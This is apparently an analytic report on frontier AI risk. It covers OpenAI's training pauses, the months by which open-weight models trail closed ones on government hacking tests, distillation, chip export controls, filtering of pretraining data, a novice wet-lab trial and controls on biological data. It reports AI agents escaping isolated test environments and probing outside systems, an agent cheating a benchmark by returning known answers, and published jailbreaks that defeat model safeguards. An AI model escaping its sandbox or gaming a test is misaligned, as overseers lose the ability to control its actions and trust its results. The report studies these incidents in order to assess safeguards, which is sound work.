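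OpenAI used the pause to isolate its experiments from the internet, test its defences with simulated attacks and extend automated monitoring to more of its training. It reported great cost and delays to its research. The monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. Unlike most of the pauses in biology, this one came with specific protective work, which the people who had paused had to do themselves.

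The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the filtering and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that the company abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

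The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of the new safeguards, reports that frontier training ran without live internet access and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI had also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

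No agreement required other companies to stop at the same time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with rivals might be difficult. But OpenAI was not completely alone. Anthropic had found three cases of its own models getting out of test environments, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and suspended non-essential training.

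These pauses are good evidence against the claim that stopping would ruin a leading company. After the first, OpenAI released Astra and attracted so many users that it temporarily closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers. But neither pause lasted more than two weeks, and a company that is several months ahead can stop for that long without losing its lead. Anthropic objects to stopping for as long as a danger lasts, which nobody has tried.

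The danger also came from OpenAI's own agents, which it was trying to stop from breaking into other people's computers, and a rival's progress would not make those agents safer. Each company's agents add to the total risk, just as each virus laboratory adds to the risk of an accident, so the replication argument is a weak reason for a company not to reduce its share. OpenAI had a selfish reason to act too, because it would take the blame for another break-in. It would take less blame if strangers misused a capability they could also get elsewhere. Decisions about that kind of misuse, such as Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, are a better test of restraint.

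OpenAI still warns that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and it described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. OpenAI concluded that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. Anthropic had responded to the same fear by giving up a promise. The fear can support either response, and which is better depends largely on whether other developers would accept common rules and keep to them.

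### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision on whether to release a model. A group of senior staff advises on safety, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The NSABB could also only advise, and NIH, which ran it, had paid for the H5N1 experiments. But the scientists who made the viruses did not choose the NSABB's members, and the editors of *Science* and *Nature* decided separately whether to publish. With AI, the same company builds the model, pays for it, judges its danger and publishes it.

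AI developers also have different interests from the virologists and NIH. Virologists wanted credit for their discoveries and money for further work, and NIH wanted to defend research it had chosen to fund. AI developers have revenue at stake, but releasing a model does not always increase it. Commey points out that keeping a model on the company's own computers protects its subscriptions and its hold over users, so a company may restrict access more than safety requires. Releasing the weights can instead win users and undercut a competitor's product, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A company's preference for releasing or restricting a model is therefore weak evidence about which is safer. Pausing training has no comparable commercial benefit, so a company's claim that rivals would make its own pause pointless deserves particular scrutiny.

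*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who receives a model early during a staged release. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. The board would need money, legal authority and someone to accept liability for leaks. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed because no agency was willing to take on that kind of work.

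Governments have begun to set some requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, but said that its *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that go beyond those laws. A company can change such voluntary practices when they become inconvenient. Anthropic did so in February, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework. Laboratories could not change the American government's rules on dangerous biology, although the government itself has rewritten them repeatedly since 2012.

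## How fast AI capabilities are copied

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both depend on how close their rivals are. OpenAI could hardly tell this while it was withholding GPT-2, but outsiders have since started to measure it. They give the same tests to open-weight models and to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that does about as well.

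### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

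The models also attacked simulated company networks on their own. Completing one of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new.

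AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it had few networks and a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so getting through one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, as an attacker might, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

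The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but on separate tasks that it and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict when open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. AISI calculated the lag from models that had already been matched, all of which predated those jumps.

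### Catching up with the jump

In July 2026, the British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the next candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. They also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 failed to turn any of them into an attack that would let an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the best models did so with about 20.

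Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. Measured by first completion, the lag was only about three months, but the two most capable models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try many companies, though on a real network each failure could alert the victim.

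Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger security. On the easiest of the three, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). AISI ran too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the models.

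This largely answers the question AISI left open in July. Mythos 5 was among the most capable closed models in June, so it was presumably at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April. If so, an open-weight developer matched the spring jump within about seven months. AISI says the gap has stayed roughly the same.

The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. By December two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately built a way into it. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do so. If the lag stays at about five months while the frontier moves faster, defenders will have the same amount of time to prepare for a larger change.

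### Why the estimates differ

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It had tested the model in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its statistical model, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

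1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so the chance is even when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, counting each field equally, and then looked for the American model whose ability was closest to DeepSeek's. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

A 400-point lead on CAISI's published scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

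DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI got a larger figure partly because it used tests that DeepSeek had not chosen, some of which were not public. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and published questions may have been in the model's training data. Easy tests also hide differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics contests, so GPT-5.5 could not score much higher. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

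The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag in hacking than in general ability. GLM-5.2 was about level with a model from February 2026 in hacking, but with one from December 2025 in general ability. The research group Epoch AI found a larger lag in hacking for open-weight models as a group. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured general ability since January, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured hacking. The table shows how much the estimates vary, even for a single model.

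| Model | Skill | Source of estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | DeepSeek | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, separate tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, separate tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, networks | AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |
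| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, networks | Faisal, reporting AISI | 4.5 |
| Best open-weight models, average | General | Edwards and Emberson | 4 |

Nobody has comparable figures for help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

These estimates also leave out models that developers have built but not released. Suppose an American company keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company keeps its equivalent private for one. If the releases are four months apart, the Chinese company built its model six months later. The gap could also be smaller than release dates suggest. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says it is "quite possible" that China has very good models it has not shown anyone. Unreleased models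 matter most for a contest between states, since amateurs have to wait for a release.

### How rivals catch up

A rival can reach a capability through its own research. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, about three months after K3 came out. A developer can apparently add a lot of hacking skill to a model it already has.

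Matching a given level of capability also gets cheaper as algorithms improve. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a fairly modest test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on such tests, so the models' usefulness may have improved less than their scores.

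The most disputed way to copy AI capabilities is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many requests, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement"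 of their strategy.

China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In an earlier reply about Kimi K3 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*), China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The second point makes the denial less convincing, although a practice can be common without every accusation being true.

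Even critics of China disagree about how much of its AI progress distillation explains. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, a weaker claim than the agencies make in calling it "core". Billions of distilled tokens would be a small share of the trillions used to train a large model, but a carefully chosen set could still matter a great deal in the last stage of training.

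The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the American models. Those models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that trains its own model on their answers might reproduce their general ability but not their hacking skill. This explanation doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which CAISI found closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Moonshot also removed most of Kimi K3's weakness within months, so if distillation was the cause, the company found another way to improve the model's hacking.

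The limited release of Mythos Preview left rivals few of its answers to learn from, yet the lag hardly changed. This might suggest that distillation matters less than the agencies say, but rivals may have learned instead from GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump and was on sale from April. If the agencies are right that distillation is central, American developers partly determine how fast their rivals advance, even as they cite those rivals as a reason not to slow down.

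Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. The September advisory was about model outputs. The lag of several months between releases is what one would expect if rivals did not have the weights. But one can infer little from this lag about secret use, since a state that had stolen a model would have no reason to publish it.

### From release to use

A release date shows when a capability becomes available to somebody, but a particular person may be able to use it much later, or earlier. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, up to twelve days later. An attacker who wanted to avoid Moonshot's servers had to wait for the weights and then needed somewhere to run the model.

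Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 specialised chips, which are far beyond an amateur's budget but well within a state's. Other models need less hardware. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about a month after Kimi K3, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's total. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would fill four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Kimi K3's would fill 38. Running either model would take additional memory.

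If the model size needed for Kimi K3's abilities fell tenfold a year, as Puri found for simpler abilities, an equivalent model would need about six chips after one year and less than one chip after two. On this estimate, an amateur who wanted to run such a model privately would have to wait one or two years after K3's release. The size needed for hacking skill may not fall as fast.

Someone who does not need privacy can rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model. Faisal reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42 in fees. The hardware barrier therefore protects people mainly if the companies that rent out chips or models check what their customers do with them. A criminal also needs a target and a way to make money from a break-in, and AISI's tests did not measure either.

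### Copies without safeguards

People who fear that restriction helps worse actors can point to how open-weight models respond to dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

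CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop a working attack when the request gave no bad motive, so an attacker could leave the motive out. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models CAISI tested but fewer than the other Chinese ones. Refusals also matter less once a model's weights are public.

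This is fair evidence that Z.ai protected its model less well than Anthropic did, but weaker evidence that restriction put the capability in worse hands. That would be true only if Z.ai built or released GLM-5.2 because American companies held back, and it had commercial reasons to do so anyway. Restriction did lead Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, but Hugging Face was defending itself. Closed models aren't secure either. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general methods for defeating the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the companies that run those models can at least fix such weaknesses.

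Chinese developers have shown some restraint too. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the model would not push the limits of what was freely available. Constantin reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, while the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

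Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro by how much risk it added beyond models already available, a baseline that rises as more capable models are released. On the test Moonshot chose, it reported that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7%, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added nothing new. But on AISI's networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so whether it met Moonshot's aim depends on the test used. K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks.

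### What could lengthen the lag

Each route calls for a different restriction. Better security could prevent theft but would not stop independent research. Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of requests and limiting access to their best models. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, notes that the American agencies recommended defensive measures to companies. Measures against distillation burden honest customers, and a determined company can spread its requests across many accounts. They would add most to the lag if distillation is the core of Chinese development, but little if it is a supplement.

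Export controls on chips limit the training a rival can do, whichever method it uses. Suppose a control cuts the rival's computing power by a factor of k, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year. If the rival's chip supply then stays constant, the control delays it by log k / log r years. The table uses the lowest and highest values of r that Barnett cites.

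| Cut in computing power | Delay if r is 3 | Delay if r is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| To a third | 12 months | 3 months |
| To a tenth | 25 months | 7 months |

Even the shortest of these delays would add substantially to a lag of four to eight months. The measured lag may already include part of the delay, since the United States has restricted chip sales to China for years. The calculation also assumes that the rival is limited by computing power. A company that learns from a stronger model's outputs may need less computing power, and one that can smuggle chips or rent them abroad loses less of it than intended. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. If that is true, Kimi K3 is evidence that Moonshot got around the controls, but it provides little evidence of what the company could have built without those chips.

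Controls are much less useful against people who only want to run a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Puri estimated that ten older chips, which anyone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would provide enough computing power for any of several criminal campaigns, including voice-cloning fraud and large networks of fake accounts. Common business and scientific uses of AI needed more, so a limit low enough to stop the criminals would also stop hospitals and call centres. The US Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, but a government cannot recover a published model that way.

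For amateurs, the most important date is when somebody publishes the weights, which developers can choose to postpone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it during that time. Two weeks gives defenders very little time. In Commey's formula, if defenders need three months on average and adversaries need six, a typical defender has a 14% chance of finishing within two weeks.

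A longer wait before publishing weights would help more, but only if every developer with a comparable model also waited. Several Chinese companies now have such models, and American law cannot make them wait. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open-weight models even in the United States, so an agreement on when to publish would have almost nothing to build on.

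## Experiments on withholding biological knowledge

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make anyone keep its safeguards, but it can decide beforehand what the model learns. Researchers can test this kind of restriction better than most other restrictions, because they can train the same model with and without the dangerous knowledge. They can also compare what one group of volunteers manages to do with AI models and what another group manages without them.

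### Leaving knowledge out of a language model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous documents from the collection before training. Developers define what counts as dangerous and build a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, that scores every document. They remove the documents that score above a threshold and train the model from scratch on the rest. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered collection and give both models the same tests, some about weapons and some about harmless subjects. A stricter threshold removes more dangerous material, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology.

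*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data lowered a medium-sized model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment is stronger evidence that filtering can be selective than that it would stop a more capable model from helping an attacker.

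Deciding what to remove was also difficult. The classifier that did best on sample documents written by an AI model did not help with real ones. When Chen and colleagues added it to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether somebody could put withheld biological knowledge back into open-weight language models. UK AISI, which took part, reports that filtering the pretraining data could resist later training more than ten times as well as defences added after pretraining. Casper said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

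That was too optimistic. Defences added after training are so weak that a filter ten times as strong can still be cheap to overcome. UK AISI researchers later estimated that undoing the filter would cost very little for someone who had suitable documents and knew how to train a model. Those requirements would stop many people, but not a competent group.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much companies rely on filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large developers are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI did say that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for gpt-oss. The filter may be why gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but nobody can tell without comparing it to the same model trained on unfiltered data.

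### Filtering protein models

Protein language models are AI models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to fill in hidden parts of these chains. Scientists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and a few have left virus data out of training as a precaution.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested that precaution for UK AISI in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained versions of a widely used model, ESM-2, at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some versions learned from the full collection of proteins, and others from filtered collections. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and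 their close relatives. The researchers then tested how well each version could fill in hidden parts of proteins, rank mutations by their effects, and identify which distant parts of a protein touch.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues scored how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

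| Proteins | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with all viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

On viral proteins, the filtered model therefore got only 36% of the benefit of greater size, though with so few viral tests the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 60%. On the mutation test, filtering made a statistically significant difference only for the two largest models.

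Larger models lost more performance on all three tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had reported the same pattern in small language models. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless. But the losses varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the ranking of mutations in the influenza family barely changed. A developer that reports only the average loss could give a false impression of how well the filter protects against a particular virus.

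The protection was also not durable, since further training restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The retraining cost more for larger models but was cheap even for the largest. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once and used a single type of model, so the exact figures may not hold for other types. The tests also measure predictions about proteins, and nobody has worked out how much a lower score reduces the risk of harm. A model could do much worse on the tests without becoming much less useful to an attacker.

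Filtering still makes misuse harder, because downloading and running the model is no longer enough. However, only one person has to undo the filter and share the result. Suppose 100 people who want to misuse a model can run it, but only five of them can retrain it. The filter stops the other 95 until one of the five posts a retrained copy, which all of them can then run. The replication argument is strongest here, because people can use the copy without the skill needed to make it.

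Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers or governments may also have to control access to the models or the data. They describe a related technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. A developer could publish the model without that part and give the complete version only to trusted users, giving them something like a defender-first window.

### Novices in a real laboratory

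Keeping knowledge out of a model is worthwhile only if a model with that knowledge would let people do more harm. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, but made no clear difference to their long written answers about virology.

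Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which such tests do not measure. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore had 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, work in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

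For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without instructors, using harmless materials to carry out tasks that simulated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the number who completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, the ends of this interval correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% for the AI group. The result is therefore compatible with AI having seriously hindered participants or having more than doubled their success rate.

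The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they consulted expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but not against a moderate one.

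The other results mostly favoured the AI group. In this group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, which was a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and having AI may have influenced who stayed.

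Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

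*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the novices' conversations and laboratory notebooks to show that the models had often given wrong advice. A lack of manual skill, which no chatbot could supply, therefore does not fully explain the novices' failures. In one task, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials seemed to have requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

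The 41% is not an estimate of how many would have succeeded with perfect advice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that part of the barrier was information, which newer models can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better. People are also getting more practice at using AI. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience as a security strategy.

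Nobody has yet shown how much the newer models help novices in a laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The most recent evidence comes from testing the models themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model was highly capable in biology but not a distinct step change from earlier ones. Before the 2025 trial, o3 was already beating most virologists on test questions, so high scores alone are not enough to predict the result of a new trial.

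Even if AI made novices much more successful in a laboratory, the danger would not increase by the same factor. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a repeat of the trial finding that AI made novices five times as successful. This is only a judgement, but it is reasonable to expect the other obstacles to reduce the effect somewhat.

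### Controlling the data

If anyone with the right data can undo a filter, it makes sense to consider restricting the data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). The idea grew out of a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, after which more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI models design dangerous pathogens. Inglesby, who had criticised the horsepox paper, and Imperiale, who had voted to publish both H5N1 papers, helped write the proposal.

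*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sorts biological data into five levels, with controls that would get stricter at each level. The lowest level contains the vast majority of data and would have no restrictions. The highest contains data linking changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater transmissibility, virulence or ability to evade immunity. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer and take away only checked results, as medical researchers already do with patient records.

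The replication argument against this proposal is that others already have the data or could reproduce it. The first claim is largely right for existing data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so the proposal would do little to make the filtering of models like ESM-2 more durable. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can withdraw public data, and they apply their controls only to data that does not exist yet.

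The most dangerous kind of new data is harder to replicate than a model because someone has to experiment on viruses to get it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that AI tools for biology will still need large datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of that report's chapter on data, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

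By contrast, the software is becoming easy to replicate. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the training data for three biological design tools and twelve hours on one chip to rebuild a main function of each. The agents had no internet access and saw either the whole paper describing the tool or just its abstract. On the main measure of performance, all four AI models tested, two of them open-weight, matched a commercial tool whose code is secret. Claude Opus 5 also matched a well-known protein design tool from the abstract alone. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, and one cheated by returning known protein structures. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31.

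The agents may have used code memorized in training, though this is less likely for the commercial tool, whose code was never public. They also worked towards a single score, so matching the tool's score does not mean they reproduced everything it can do. Still, keeping code private or leaving details out of a paper seems to give little protection if the data is available. Every agent received the data, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done without it.

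Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that data matters. When they removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, and learning about other viruses did not make up for it. Restricting a small class of data could therefore have an effect without restricting the rest of virology. They also found that removing more data had diminishing returns. In the second-largest model, removing 42 times as many proteins made the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large.

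Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their highest levels depend on the assumption that AI models need laboratory measurements to predict how dangerous a virus will be. Some models already predict how well viruses function from genetic sequences alone. If these models improve enough, restricting access to the measurements would provide very little protection, and the levels would need revision.

As with journals and DNA companies, a single laboratory outside the rules could defeat the controls, so the countries that fund this work would have to agree on them. Bloomfield and colleagues would exempt any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because health researchers need to share data quickly. This exemption is sensible, but it could also weaken the controls, because nobody could withdraw the data after the outbreak.

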